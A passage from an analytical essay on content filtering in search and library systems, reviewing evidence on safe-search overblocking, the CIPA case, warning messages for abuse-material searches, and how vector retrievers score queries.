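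At first, Tsang writes, the museum wouldn't tell readers that a list of these books existed. The few people who saw the books were mainly members of the elite approved by the Keeper of Printed Books. So a reader had to learn from another source that the museum owned a book, and also needed permission to see it.

The journalist Peter Fryer attacked the practice in a 1966 book, *Private Case – Public Scandal*. That October, shortly before the book came out, the museum celebrated the completion of a new catalogue with 263 volumes and more than four million entries. Coleman, in *GK3 At The British Museum*, reports that the director, Sir Frank Francis, admitted the catalogue left out the Private Case. Francis said the museum would add those books gradually, but he couldn't say when.

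The museum also had a second, more secret group of books with the shelf-mark SS, which it suppressed for reasons that included libel and state secrets. The Principal Keeper of Printed Books, A. H. Chaplin, told Coleman that he didn't know what the letters stood for and had never seen the books. The reading room superintendent hadn't seen them either, and wasn't sure he was allowed to. People who have to enforce someone else's secret rule often can't explain it, and Ex Libris' first reply to the librarians reads a little like this.

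Tsang credits Fryer's persistence for the museum's change of course. The museum made the list public and opened the books to general readers from the mid-1960s, but didn't finish moving the entries into the general catalogue until 1983. Tsang also points out that the restrictions helped to preserve the collection. That is a fair reason to lock up a rare book but not to hide its catalogue entry, because a library can list a book and still make readers apply to see it. A search system could do the same with a restricted document, and later proposals for notice and local control build on similar ideas.

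### Would anyone notice today?

Librarians noticed the Tulsa errors within a week. POPLINE's block, which shortened some lists without warning, lasted about a month before Won asked about it, and the museum's omissions lasted more than a century. Much of the difference is probably due to how easy each problem was to see, though Victorian readers were also less likely to complain about missing erotica than American librarians were about missing history.

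Won's method of comparing an exact result count with an earlier one would also be much less useful in AI search. Tay observes in *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me* that this count disappears when a system returns only the closest few matches. Research Assistant normally offers five articles whether the index holds 50 on the subject or 5,000. If a document filter quietly removed a hundred, the user would probably still see five. They might be different articles, but that alone wouldn't make anyone suspicious, because the model sometimes writes a new query for the same question.

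So the error message was irritating but useful to librarians. Its effect on students is less clear. Singley predicted, "with near certainty", that a student at the school who got the error when searching for the Tulsa race massacre would switch topics and probably not tell a librarian or a teacher. Singley wrote that such a student would take the message to mean that the topic wasn't worth pursuing.

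This is a prediction by someone who knows the students, but nobody had seen them do it, because the school had kept the tool hidden from them. The part about silence is easy to believe. Many people must have searched POPLINE for abortion in the month before Won wrote to Dickson, yet according to accounts of the episode, it was a professional searcher with an old result to compare who discovered the problem. A library might not find out from its own statistics either, because the actions that Ex Libris lists for libraries to count in the Primo tool include searches, repeated searches and thumbs-up clicks, but not failed answers.

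The part about switching topics is more doubtful. A student who has already read a chapter on Tulsa could add a few words to the question, use the ordinary search box or go to Google. A student who picked the topic five minutes earlier has less reason to try again, and Singley may well be right about that student. Tay wrote in his 2026 retrospective that he wasn't yet sure how serious the problem is. That depends largely on what students do after an error.

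A school could find out with a fairly simple experiment. Each student in a class would choose a history topic from a list, and the tool would return the error to a random half of them on their first search. The teacher would count how many in each half changed topic, and how many of those who saw the error mentioned it to anyone before the teacher explained the experiment.

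## How many mistakes do safe-search filters make?

Outsiders have tested pornography filters much more than Clarivate's filter, sometimes very thoroughly. Most of the tests are about twenty years old, so their figures describe filters that hardly anyone uses now, but they show how making a filter stricter changes its mistakes.

### How a filter decides

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden sites. It rarely blocks the wrong site if somebody has checked every entry, but new sites appear faster than anyone can add them. A keyword filter can catch new pages by matching certain words, but it doesn't account for their context. In *Empirical Analysis of Google SafeSearch* (2003), Benjamin Edelman found that SafeSearch hid a page called "Hardcore Visual Basic Programming".

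Some early filters were even cruder. In the 1990s the Electronic Privacy Information Center ran 100 searches on the search engine AltaVista and repeated them on a site that advertised itself as family-friendly. Its report *Faulty Filters* lists 1,737 results for "Hillside Elementary" on AltaVista and 20 on the filtered site.

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples and gives each new page a score for how explicit it seems. A text classifier weighs many words together, and an image classifier examines the pictures. Commercial filters combine these methods with lists. They sort sites into categories such as "Pornography" or "Violence", and a library chooses which categories to block. The library can also exempt categories such as "Medical" and correct errors on individual sites.

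Web filters barely analysed images in the early 2000s. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. American Library Association* (2003) quotes a lower court's finding that none of the filtering companies questioned in the case used image recognition to categorise sites, so their software could miss a page of explicit photographs with no text. The lower court thought image recognition was unlikely to improve much soon, but it has since improved greatly, which is a good reason not to apply the old error rates to current filters.

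Whatever produces the score, somebody has to choose a threshold *t*. The filter blocks a page if its score *s* is at least *t*, so

underblocking rate = share of explicit pages with s < t

overblocking rate = share of harmless pages with s ≥ t

Suppose a page about breast cancer scores 0.6 and a coyly worded pornographic page scores 0.5. With *t* at 0.7, the filter wrongly shows the pornography. Lowering *t* to 0.5 hides the pornography but also hides the cancer page, and no other threshold gets both pages right. The filter needs a more accurate score, perhaps from analyzing the pictures.

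### What Google hid in 2003

Edelman, then at Harvard's Berkman Center, ran about 2,500 searches both with and without SafeSearch and recorded which pages disappeared when it was on. He listed 15,796 missing addresses, concentrating on those that looked like mistakes. The list included the Library of Congress's index of legislation, Northeastern University's home page and a chemistry class at Middlebury College.

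Of the searches for American states and their capitals, 16% lost at least one of the top ten results, and 98% lost at least one of the top hundred. Even a low error rate can produce the second figure, because the filter has a hundred chances to make a mistake. If every result had the same independent chance of being removed, a chance of about 2% would produce the first figure and about 4% the second.

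These are only rough guides to SafeSearch's accuracy, because Edelman picked the search terms himself, without any system. The omissions also changed from day to day, according to the Berkman Center's *Keywords with Omissions from Google SafeSearch*. Edelman saw that some explicit pages got through but didn't measure how many.

Some of the missing pages weren't classification errors. Google had no saved copy of about 27% of the missing pages, and it told Search Engine Watch (*Harvard Criticizes Google's Adult Content Filter*) that SafeSearch automatically dropped any page Google had never read and knew only from other sites' links. Blocking every page the software can't check may suit a parent but would serve a historian poorly.

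SafeSearch was especially erratic on pages about sex that weren't pornographic. It removed six of the top ten results for "sexuality", including a peer-reviewed journal, but kept the website of the Society for the Scientific Study of Sexuality. It also hid the sites of the White House's drug control office and 1-800-Gambler, a helpline for problem gamblers. Pages that warn about drugs or gambling use many of the same words as pages that promote them.

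Users couldn't tell that SafeSearch had removed results, because it moved the next result up to fill each gap. Edelman suggested showing the number of results removed, with a link to see them. When he did his tests, Google gave instructions for reporting explicit pages that SafeSearch had missed, but not harmless pages it had hidden. By 10 April 2003, Google had added a procedure for reporting those too.

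### Health information at three settings

Richardson, Resnick and colleagues (2002) used a better design in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, a study funded by the Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health charity. They imitated teenagers by running 24 searches on health topics and six for pornography, then sorted the results by hand into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and 1,004 others. They tested seven filtering products, six of them common in schools and libraries, at two or three settings each.

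At the least restrictive setting, the products blocked an average of 87% of the pornography and 1.4% of the health sites. A moderate setting blocked 90% of the pornography and 5% of the health sites, and the most restrictive setting blocked 91% and 24%. For the sites in the study, moving from the least to the most restrictive setting would block about 20 more pornographic sites and about 560 more health sites.

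HealthDay's *Net Filters Block Some Health Topics* (2002) explains that the stricter settings also covered subjects such as nudity and violence. A guide to breast examination does contain nudity, so a filter that blocked it at the strictest setting may have been working as intended, but a teenager looking for the guide would still be unable to read it.

The setting mattered more than the product. At the loosest setting, the best product blocked 0.6% of health sites and the worst blocked 2.3%. Victoria Rideout of the foundation told Government Technology that "a little filtering is probably OK". But few institutions seem to have filtered so lightly. InternetNews' *Study: Net Filtering Blocks Useful Content* describes a survey of 20 school districts and library systems, only one of which used the least restrictive setting.

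The filters also made mistakes more often than average on some subjects. Even at the loosest setting, they blocked about 10% of the health sites found with some search terms related to sex, such as "condoms" and "safe sex", or to homosexuality, such as "gay". A teenager worried about HIV would probably have been more likely to notice the filter than one with diabetes.

### A random sample of the web

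The most thorough test came out of a lawsuit over the Child Online Protection Act of 1998, which required commercial pornography sites to check visitors' ages. The government had to show that less restrictive methods, such as filters, would not work as well. The Department of Justice commissioned a study of filters and demanded data from the search companies. Google fought the demand, and a court ordered it to supply a sample of its index but no queries.

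The statistician Philip Stark designed the tests and summarised them in *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*. He had random samples of the Google and MSN indexes and about 1.3 billion queries from one week of searches on AOL, MSN and Yahoo. A team at the consultancy CRA International tried to open 68,150 pages, including results from a sample of those queries, and classified the 63,105 that opened. About 1.1% of the pages in each index were adult entertainment, compared with 1.7% of the results of real searches and 14.1% of the results of the most popular queries.

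Stark then estimated how 15 filter settings would handle the pages. The table shows six of them on the results of real searches.

| Filter setting | Adult results missed | Clean results blocked |
|---|---|---|
| AOL Mature Teen | 6.2% | 12.5% |
| 8e6 | 7.3% | 7.5% |
| SafeEyes | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| McAfee Young Teen | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| ContentProtect Custom | 20.4% | 0.0% |
| Norton Custom | 43.4% | 0.0% |

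Most of the table shows the expected trade-off, but McAfee's setting did worse than SafeEyes on both measures, so switching from McAfee to SafeEyes could reduce both kinds of mistake. Changing a filter's settings could also help. ContentProtect's default blocked 6.4% of clean results, while the custom version blocked none in the sample and missed only two percentage points more of the adult results.

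Even a filter with a low overblocking rate can block many more clean pages than adult ones when adult pages are rare. In the search indexes, clean pages outnumbered adult pages by about ninety to one, and the AOL setting would block 22 or 23 clean pages for every adult page it blocked. That ratio would fall to about 7.6 to one on ordinary search results and about 1.1 to one on the most popular searches, where adult pages were common.

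Stark's overblocking rates are probably too low. He tested the filters on pages with no nudity and no reference to sex, which should be the easiest to recognise as harmless. The classifiers at CRA put another 890 pages in separate categories, including pages that showed genitalia for artistic or educational reasons. Richardson and colleagues' results for "condoms" suggest that the filters would have done worse on those.

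The underblocking rates also depend on whether one counts results or queries. The AOL setting missed 6.2% of adult results, but Stark's figure by query was 15.6%, presumably because a query counts as a failure if even one adult result gets through.

### Are today's filters better?

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the filters that search engines use now. The closest recent evidence comes from *Accessing LGBTQ+ Content in One US State*, for which researchers tried to open LGBTQ+ material in public libraries across a Southern state. Earlier studies had found that some libraries' filters blocked such pages, but this time the material was "overwhelmingly accessible". The researchers concluded that filtering had become more routine and less controversial than its reputation suggested.

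That is encouraging, because this was one of the subjects the filters of 2002 handled badly. But the test covered only one subject in one state, and it didn't measure how much pornography the same filters let through, so a library could do very well on it by setting its filter very loosely.

### Do filters protect children?

Even an accurate filter can do little to protect children, who may have an unfiltered phone or a friend with one, or may know how to turn the filter off. Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash, at the University of Oxford, therefore asked whether children in homes with filters saw less of the material filters are meant to block.

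In *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (2017), Przybylski and Nash analysed interviews with 515 British adolescents aged 12 to 15 and their parents. Of the parents, 115 used their internet provider's filter, 277 didn't, and 123 didn't know whether they did. The adolescents reported whether they had had any of seven unpleasant experiences online in the past year. Przybylski and Nash found no sign that filters reduced any of these experiences.

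This study is weak evidence about whether filters reduce exposure to pornography. The seven experiences included being cheated out of money and having someone else use their password, which content filters aren't designed to prevent. Only 2% of the adolescents, or about ten of them, said they had seen something sexual that made them uncomfortable. With so few cases, the effect of even a very good filter would be hard to detect.

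*Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018) is more to the point. In it, Przybylski and Nash first used a 2010 survey with usable answers from 13,176 pairs of parents and children, nearly all in the European Union. About 23% of children in homes without filters had seen sexual images online in the past year, compared with 16% in homes with them. Borrowing a measure from medicine, they worked out how many households would have to filter to keep one more child from seeing such images:

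households needed = 1 / (risk without filter − risk with filter)

The answer was about 15. The researchers had decided that any number above 10 would be too high for the benefit to matter in practice, so they called it practically insignificant.

That seems too harsh, because even if a filter prevented every exposure, about four households would have had to use it to protect one child. For violent pornography, which only 3.7% of children without filters had seen, the figure would have been 27 households, so even a perfect filter would have failed the test. But the real benefit may be smaller than the survey suggests, because parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to use filters as parents of 16-year-olds, and younger children see less sexual material anyway.

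Przybylski and Nash then preregistered their analysis plan and surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their parents. About 39% of the adolescents had seen sexual images in the past six months, and the rate was about the same whether or not their parents used filters. By my calculation, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about six percentage points either way. That rules out the ten-point benefit the survey was looking for. But filters could still reduce exposure by four or five points, so Przybylski and Nash go too far in calling them "entirely ineffective".

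Of those with filters, 14% had seen violent pornography, compared with 7% of those without. It is hard to see how a filter would cause this. Perhaps some parents installed one after discovering what their child had been watching, but a survey at a single point in time can't show whether the filter or the viewing came first.

The yes-or-no question may also have hidden a real benefit. Suppose, as an invented example, that a child would come across 30 explicit pages in six months, and a filter has a 90% chance of blocking each one independently. The child would see about three pages, but would still have a 96% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). A survey that recorded only whether the child had seen anything would show almost no effect. This explanation reconciles Stark's results with the British survey fairly well, but checking it would require counting exposures.

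Przybylski and Nash called for a randomised trial, which would control for both children's age and parents' anxiety. Evidence was still limited years later. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *Minors are Not Accessing Porn at Unprecedented Levels* (2024), a campaign document, cites Stoilova and colleagues (2023) as finding little sound research on whether particular filters do what people buy them to do. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, surveyed American parents about their children's exposure, but didn't survey the children or test any filters.

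### "Please disable the entire filter"

In 2000 Congress passed the Children's Internet Protection Act, which requires libraries to use filters if they accept certain federal money for internet access. The filters must block obscene images and child sexual abuse images for everyone, and images that are "harmful to minors" for minors. The Act covers only images, but the filters of the time worked by analyzing text.

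The American Library Association and others sued, and a lower court struck down the library provisions in 2002. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 2003 by six votes to three. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, compared filtering to choosing books. Most libraries don't buy pornography, and he thought they should be just as free to exclude it from their internet service. He thought any constitutional worry about harmless sites blocked by mistake was "dispelled by the ease with which patrons may have the filtering software disabled".

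The Act lets library staff turn off a filter for "bona fide research or other lawful purposes". The government's lawyer assured the justices that an adult wouldn't have to explain why he wanted it off. Justice Kennedy wrote that if librarians did this without significant delay, there was "little to this case". He added that readers could bring a new challenge if some libraries couldn't or wouldn't do it. Justice Breyer thought that an adult need only say "Please disable the entire filter", and that this was no worse than asking for a book from closed stacks. The government needed at least one of these two votes to win, so the assurance was important to its case.

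Justice Stevens, dissenting, compared the law to keeping much of a library in "unmarked, locked rooms or cabinets". Readers could ask for the key, but they couldn't tell whether it was worth asking because they wouldn't know what was inside. The British Museum's readers had faced a similar problem with the Private Case. The lower court had also worried that some people would be too embarrassed to ask. Rehnquist replied that the Constitution doesn't guarantee library users freedom from embarrassment.

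### Do readers ask?

Nobody seems to have counted how many do. The lower court said that unblocking a site might take days and might be impossible at small branches, though Kennedy noted that this wasn't a formal finding. The American Library Association's *Internet Filtering* says that turning off filters for adults "often doesn't happen". Some libraries don't control their own filter, and some staff aren't sure what adults may legally see. The Association isn't neutral, since it lost the case and has opposed filters for decades, but these obstacles are specific and believable.

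A library can make it easier for adults to ask for the filter to be turned off. USAC, the company that administers one of the federal programmes, says a library may use a sign-in page on which adults confirm that they have a lawful purpose. They then don't have to ask a librarian in person. The ACLU of Rhode Island's *Bowdler's Legacy* urged libraries in that state to make their filters easier to disable.

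*Regulating Internet access and content in UK public libraries* found that all 80 library authorities that answered its survey used internet filters, although 61% of those invited didn't respond. *You don't come to the library to look at porn and stuff like that* (Cooke, Spacey and colleagues, 2014) drew on the same project and reported that librarians and users were mostly content with filtering.

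However, readers may have few complaints either because the filter makes few mistakes or because they don't notice its mistakes. A library filter at least shows a message when a reader tries to open a blocked site, while SafeSearch showed no message for the results it hid. A library could compare the number of requests with the number of harmless sites its filter blocked in the same month, but it would have to log what people tried to read.

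### From pornography to poisons

Dangerous instructions are harder to recognise than pornography. A classifier can usually identify an explicit photograph without knowing why it was taken, but a poison centre's advice and a poisoner's guide may name the same household products. The old filters had their highest error rates on harmless pages that resembled the ones they were meant to block, such as safe-sex advice. Most of the harmless pages that a filter for dangerous chemistry came close to blocking would resemble dangerous ones in this way, so an average error rate from tests on pornography would be a serious underestimate. Dangerous instructions are also presumably much rarer than pornography, which would further increase the number of pages wrongly blocked for each one rightly blocked.

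How much a missed page matters also depends on what the user wants. Many people turn on safe search to avoid pornography, and a filter that hides nine in ten explicit pages does most of what they want. But someone looking for a way to hurt people may need only one page that the filter missed. The surveys of adolescents suggest that a filter can block most of the pages it targets while barely changing how many people see at least one.

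The Supreme Court's remedy for overblocking, letting any adult turn off the filter without giving a reason, transfers worst of all to weapons instructions. It does little harm with pornography, since adults are entitled to see nearly everything behind the filter, but a filter for weapons instructions that worked the same way would stop only people who didn't think to ask. The library would have to check who was asking and why, as the Geological Survey proposed to do for its water data, and the delay and embarrassment that Breyer thought minor would become much larger. A toxicologist blocked by mistake might wait days for a page, whereas a library user in 2003 could, at least in theory, have opened it by asking at the desk.

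## Do warnings and referrals work better than blocking?

A warning would delay the toxicologist by only a few seconds, since she could read it and continue. Designers can therefore show warnings and helpline numbers to many more people than they could reasonably refuse, although the people they are worried about can also ignore the warning and continue.

Most of the research concerns searches for child sexual abuse material, and nearly all the studies took place in countries where possessing it is a crime. Search companies there can block it without blocking anything people have a right to see, and their warnings can truthfully mention arrest. Most dangerous information is legal to read, so the results may not apply to it.

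Companies trigger these warnings in different ways. Google mainly uses classifiers that look for queries combining something sexually explicit with a reference to a child (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, 2026). The warning appears in a box above results that Google has already filtered. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, keeps a list of more than 28,000 banned terms, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images. The storage company Mega can't see its users' encrypted files, so it relies on people to report links to abuse material. It disables the account behind a reported link and shows a warning to anyone who later tries to open it. Mega doesn't have to guess what a query means, but it can only act on links that somebody has reported.

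### The clean-up of 2013

In July 2013 the British prime minister, David Cameron, publicly called on Google and Microsoft to act against child abuse material. The companies announced their response on 18 November. Hui (2013) reported in *Google, Microsoft block child abuse search results* that Google had cleaned up the results for more than 100,000 search terms. Google attached warnings to far fewer queries, 13,000 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google and Microsoft Bow to Cameron's Pressure on Child Pornography*. In these warnings, Google and children's charities would point out that the material was illegal and suggest where to get help.

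In *Web-based child pornography*, Steel (2015) used Google's public search-trend data to follow 72 English search terms from January 2011 to August 2014. Searches for them fell by 67%, while searches for adult pornography held steady. The fall began in July 2013, four months before the announcement. Google's Eric Schmidt said in November that more than 200 people had been working on the problem for three months, so some changes may have reached users before the announcement. The headlines about Cameron's demand may also have frightened people.

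Steel's figures can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the cleaned-up results, because Google introduced them together. People would probably stop typing a query that no longer found anything, with or without a warning. The data also count searches rather than people, so some of the drop may come from people who used to try six variations and now give up after one.

Critics at the time expected people to look for the same material elsewhere. Christian Berg, whose company Netclean makes software for tracing abuse images, told IT Pro's *Google and Microsoft search blocks won't halt spread of online child abuse* that blocking would "deter some of the curious, but will ultimately drive criminals elsewhere". Steel checked one possible destination, the Russian search engine Yandex, which had not introduced similar controls. Searches for the same terms neither fell nor rose there,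 which is fairly good evidence against a large move to other ordinary search engines. Steel did not test for a move to file-sharing networks or the dark web.

### A trap on a fitness site

Jeremy Prichard and his colleagues ran randomised trials that isolate the effect of a warning much better. They built a honeypot, a fake website that records what its visitors try to do. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's review of crime prevention programmes, the site offered articles on bodybuilding and drew in young Australian men through social media. It also carried fake advertisements for pornography. A man who clicked on one went either straight to the pornography site's entrance page or to a warning that he had to dismiss first. Anyone who then pressed "enter" learned that the site was down for maintenance.

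The researchers couldn't legally or ethically offer abuse material, so they used substitutes. In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) used bait advertising "barely legal" pornography, which shows adults who look younger. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) advertised a site where men could swap sexual pictures of women. In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024) used "barely legal" pornography again and added warnings that offered help.

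| Trial | Participants | Tried to enter, no warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 419 | 73% | 48–62% |
| 2022 | 528 | 60% | 38–43% |
| 2024 | 474 | about 75% | 35–47% |

The warnings deterred about 15% to 53% of the men who would otherwise have tried to enter, depending on the wording. CrimeSolutions rates the method "Effective" based on the first two trials. That rating is a little generous, because it considers only one warning from each trial, and the one from the 2021 trial was the most successful of the four.

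These men had also clicked on an advertisement they saw while reading about muscles. Someone who types a query for abuse material has a clearer aim and may be harder to deter. The trials ended at the entrance page, so a man who turned back could then have opened another pornography site.

In 2021 the most effective warnings said that the pornography might be illegal or that police could trace visitors. A search engine couldn't honestly give those warnings about most books on poisons. The 2024 trial is more encouraging for other subjects because warnings that offered therapeutic help also worked, though somewhat less well than the one that threatened consequences.

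### Millions of warnings on Pornhub

In February 2021, Pornhub began warning British users who searched for a banned term. In March 2022 it added a chatbot called reThink, which referred them to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline for people worried about their sexual interest in children. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) covers the results up to August 2023.

About 2.2 million browsing sessions triggered at least one warning in the year for which Aylo supplied detailed records, and almost 82% of those triggered only one. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, which runs the helpline, takes this to mean that most users stopped. But the evaluation had no comparison group, and many people would have made only one such search anyway. Some of the banned terms were also ambiguous, so a user who typed one by accident and moved on would count as a success.

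The trend over time is slightly better evidence. Banned searches fell from 0.101% of all searches in July 2021, when there was only a warning, to 0.080% in July 2022, when there was also a chatbot. They rose to about 0.088% in July 2023, while the chatbot was switched off. This pattern would fit a small benefit from the chatbot, but the measurements were a year apart, and Pornhub had changed the warning's wording twice shortly before July 2023. Aylo supplied no figures from before the first warning, so the evaluation can't show what the warning itself achieved.

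Very few people took up the offer of help. Pornhub displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times, and users clicked through to the helpline's website 490 times, or about once in every 5,700 displays. The helpline traced 68 calls and chats, from 46 people, to the warning or the chatbot. Some wanted to change their behaviour, others wanted technical help removing the warning, and several were panicking because they thought they were on a police watch list. A mistaken warning can frighten someone badly, though it is much less harmful than a mistaken block.

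The foundation has since helped other companies to run warnings. Smith, Frost and Fisher (2026), in *The power of warnings to prevent online child sexual abuse*, estimate that users saw them 70 million times in 2024 and 2025 and clicked through for help 682,730 times, or about 1% of the time. They argue that clicks are only a small part of the benefit, because most people who see a warning are deterred. They may be right, but they have less evidence for deterrence than for anything else they claim about the benefit. They describe the 70 million warnings as 70 million intercepted "attempts to cause harm", although they acknowledge elsewhere that a broad trigger catches harmless behaviour. According to Umbach and colleagues, Google's own warning also appears to people looking up a news story about abuse material.

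### Changing the words

During the Covid pandemic, Google mistakenly removed the link to Stop It Now from its British warning while simplifying the design. Smith and colleagues report that clicks on the link fell from about 200 a week to none. Traffic returned when Google restored the link in autumn 2020.

Google made a deliberate change on 12 February 2025. In most countries the old warning had concentrated on how to report abuse material. The new one put confidential help first and kept the message that the material is illegal. Umbach and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, compared nine countries that got the new version with five that had never had a warning. They measured how often a session with one search for abuse material went on to include another:

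effect = (change in the nine countries) − (change in the five countries)

The share of sessions that included a second search fell by 3.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. That is roughly 38 fewer sessions per 1,000. This is the benefit of the new wording over the old, and the benefit of having a warning at all could be larger.

The measure cannot distinguish people deterred by a warning from people who stop searching for other reasons. In the fifth week after the change, the effect seemed to shrink, and the researchers traced this to news from the comparison countries. Danish police had arrested a former politician over abuse material, and curious people were searching for the story once and then stopping.

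Umbach and colleagues point out that someone who saw the warning, closed Google and opened a dark web browser would also look the same as someone who stopped searching. If half of the 38 switched to the dark web, the warning would have stopped only 19. Those who switched might still find less because the dark web is harder to use, so the warning could still have some benefit even for them. How much would depend on how easily they could get the material elsewhere.

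Users clicked a link to help in about 0.73% of sessions with the new warning. In the United Kingdom, whose old warning already had such a link, the share rose from 0.5% to 1.7%. Helplines also recorded more visitors, ranging from about one extra a day in Ireland to 58 in Germany, though the German estimate is very uncertain.

Some people who leave Google may end up at Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web. Ahmia returns no results for queries that contain any of 1,281 banned terms and instead shows a page about getting help. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the message on this page for 70 days in autumn 2025. On every tenth day Ahmia chose among nine messages at random. Eight emphasised the law, the harm to children, the user's ability to change or the user's distress, and the ninth was neutral.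 All eight drew more clicks than the neutral message, and a blunt statement that viewing the images adds to the harm drew the most.

The share of warnings that led to a click through to a self-help programme rose from 8.73% before the experiment to 15.67% during it. Ahmia had also redesigned the page, and on the random days even the neutral message drew clicks 12.17% of the time, so the new layout may account for about half of the increase. The rate of banned searches didn't detectably change.

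### Would a block have done better?

None of these studies directly compares warnings and referrals with blocking. Google, Pornhub and Ahmia all withheld abuse material from everyone and varied only the message that went with the refusal. Only the honeypot trials let people continue after a warning, and at least a third of those warned did. A working block would have kept all of them out of that particular site.

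Blocks may even make referrals more effective. Ahmia's users clicked for help far more often than Google's, probably in part because Ahmia's page gave them almost nothing else to click on, while Google still listed news and educational pages. The comparison is rough because Ahmia's users are a very different group and Ahmia counts clicks per warning rather than per session.

A warning looks much more sensible than a block for information that is legal and mostly useful, such as a page on household chemicals. Suppose, using invented figures, that one reader in 10,000 means harm, and that a warning turns back 40% of those readers and 5% of everyone else, while a block stops everyone. The warning would turn away about 1,250 harmless readers for every dangerous one, and the block about 10,000. But the warning would also let through 60% of the dangerous readers, which would be very hard to defend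 for a document that could help someone kill thousands of people.

A researcher could test this with legal material. For queries about extreme dieting, for example, a search engine could randomly show some users the ordinary results, others the same results under a warning, and others only a referral. It would then need to ask volunteers from each group what they did next, including on other websites, to find out how many had looked for the material elsewhere.

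### Suicide and extremism

Google uses similar boxes for searches about suicide and self-harm. Umbach and colleagues say that people click on these more often than on the warnings about abuse material, which is unsurprising because a person in distress has less to fear from asking for help. Google can show either kind of notice only if it recognises the query and has a suitable service to recommend in that country and language. For the 2025 warnings on abuse material, it couldn't find a therapeutic partner in South Korea, and ten other countries got only minor changes in wording. Suicide helplines are far more common, but presumably they don't cover every country and language either.

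A click on a helpline number doesn't show that the notice saved anyone. Deaths are the outcome that matters, but they are too rare for an ordinary trial to measure. If one in 10,000 searchers would die within a month without a notice, and the notice prevented a tenth of those deaths, a trial would need about 15 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Google has enough users, but it doesn't know which of them die. A more practical trial could vary the notice by region and compare the number of calls, how long callers stayed on the line and whether they felt safer afterwards.

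The Redirect Method tries something similar with extremism. Jigsaw, then a sister company of Google, developed it with the counter-extremism firm Moonshot. When somebody searched for Islamic State propaganda, an advertisement beside the results linked to videos that undercut the group's claims, such as testimony from people who had lived under its rule. The search results stayed the same. The pilot measured how many people the campaign reached and how long they watched the videos.

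Those figures show that the advertisements attracted attention, but not that they changed anyone's mind. A student writing an essay on propaganda might watch every video to the end, and a committed supporter might watch in order to argue with it. Jigsaw could have learned more by withholding the advertisements from a random half of the searches and comparing what people in each half looked for over the following month. Even then, fewer searches for propaganda might mean only that recruits had moved to a private messaging group.

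### A chatbot at the reference desk

Pornhub's chatbot is the closest of these measures to a librarian's reference interview, but it gave fixed answers, and about 80% of the people who used it just pressed buttons. Scanlan and colleagues could read only 132 of the conversations, and they judged that the chatbot had mishandled about half of the typed ones they examined. One user wrote that he had searched for a word by accident and asked how to get off the page, which a librarian could easily have explained.

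The evaluators also thought that some users sounded depressed or suicidal and would have been better off with a service such as the Samaritans, but the warning offered everyone the same helpline. That helpline closed at nine or earlier, and people used the chatbot most at about ten in the evening.

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation is now developing a version that uses generative AI and a counselling technique called motivational interviewing. It may hold a much better conversation, but it is meant to change what users want rather than find it for them, as a librarian would. That is right for someone looking for abuse material but would be odd for the toxicologist or a novelist with a question about arsenic.

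A poison control centre comes much closer to what a librarian does. If the search engine shows the centre's number to the cleaner who feels dizzy, she can call, and the staff will ask what she mixed and how long ago, then tell her what to do.

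## Can a retrieval system recognise a dangerous request?

A retriever has only the words a cleaner typed and cannot ask her what she mixed, as a poison centre could. It usually converts those words into numbers before comparing them with any documents.

### How a retriever compares texts

Older search programs match words. Many newer retrievers use an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that the encoder compresses texts of any length into vectors of the same size. The largest vectors in research have about 4,096 numbers (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, 2025), and web-scale search mostly uses fewer than a thousand.

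The retriever then scores each passage *d* against the query *q* by multiplying their vectors number by number and adding up the results, which is called a dot product:

s(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + q₃d₃ + …

In an invented example with only two numbers per vector, the household products query becomes (0.6, 0.8). A poison centre's page at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96, a poisoner's guide at (0.28, 0.96) scores about 0.94, and a cake recipe at (1, 0) scores 0.60. The retriever returns only the first two.

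The encoder learns where to place texts by training on examples in which people have marked the passages relevant to a query. Training adjusts the encoder until the marked passages score higher than others, but nobody marks whether the person asking meant well. A query that mentions a plan to kill someone will get a somewhat different vector from one that doesn't, so the vector can reflect a purpose stated in the query. If two people type the same words, they get the same vector even if their purposes differ.

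Encoders also lose distinctions that are in the text. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers on pairs of passages that differ only in a negation, such as whether a box is locked or unlocked, with one query for each passage. A retriever passed only if it ranked the right passage first for both queries, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. DPR, an older retriever, scored 6.5%, OpenAI's larger encoder 22.6%, and the best vector retriever 39%. Scores far below 25% mean the retriever usually put the same passage first for both queries. OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model that read the query and the passages together, scored 77%.

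A warning never to mix two products and an instruction to mix them may differ by a single word. A vector retriever could easily give them nearly the same score, which is a problem for safety.

### Six retrievers and 520 harmful requests

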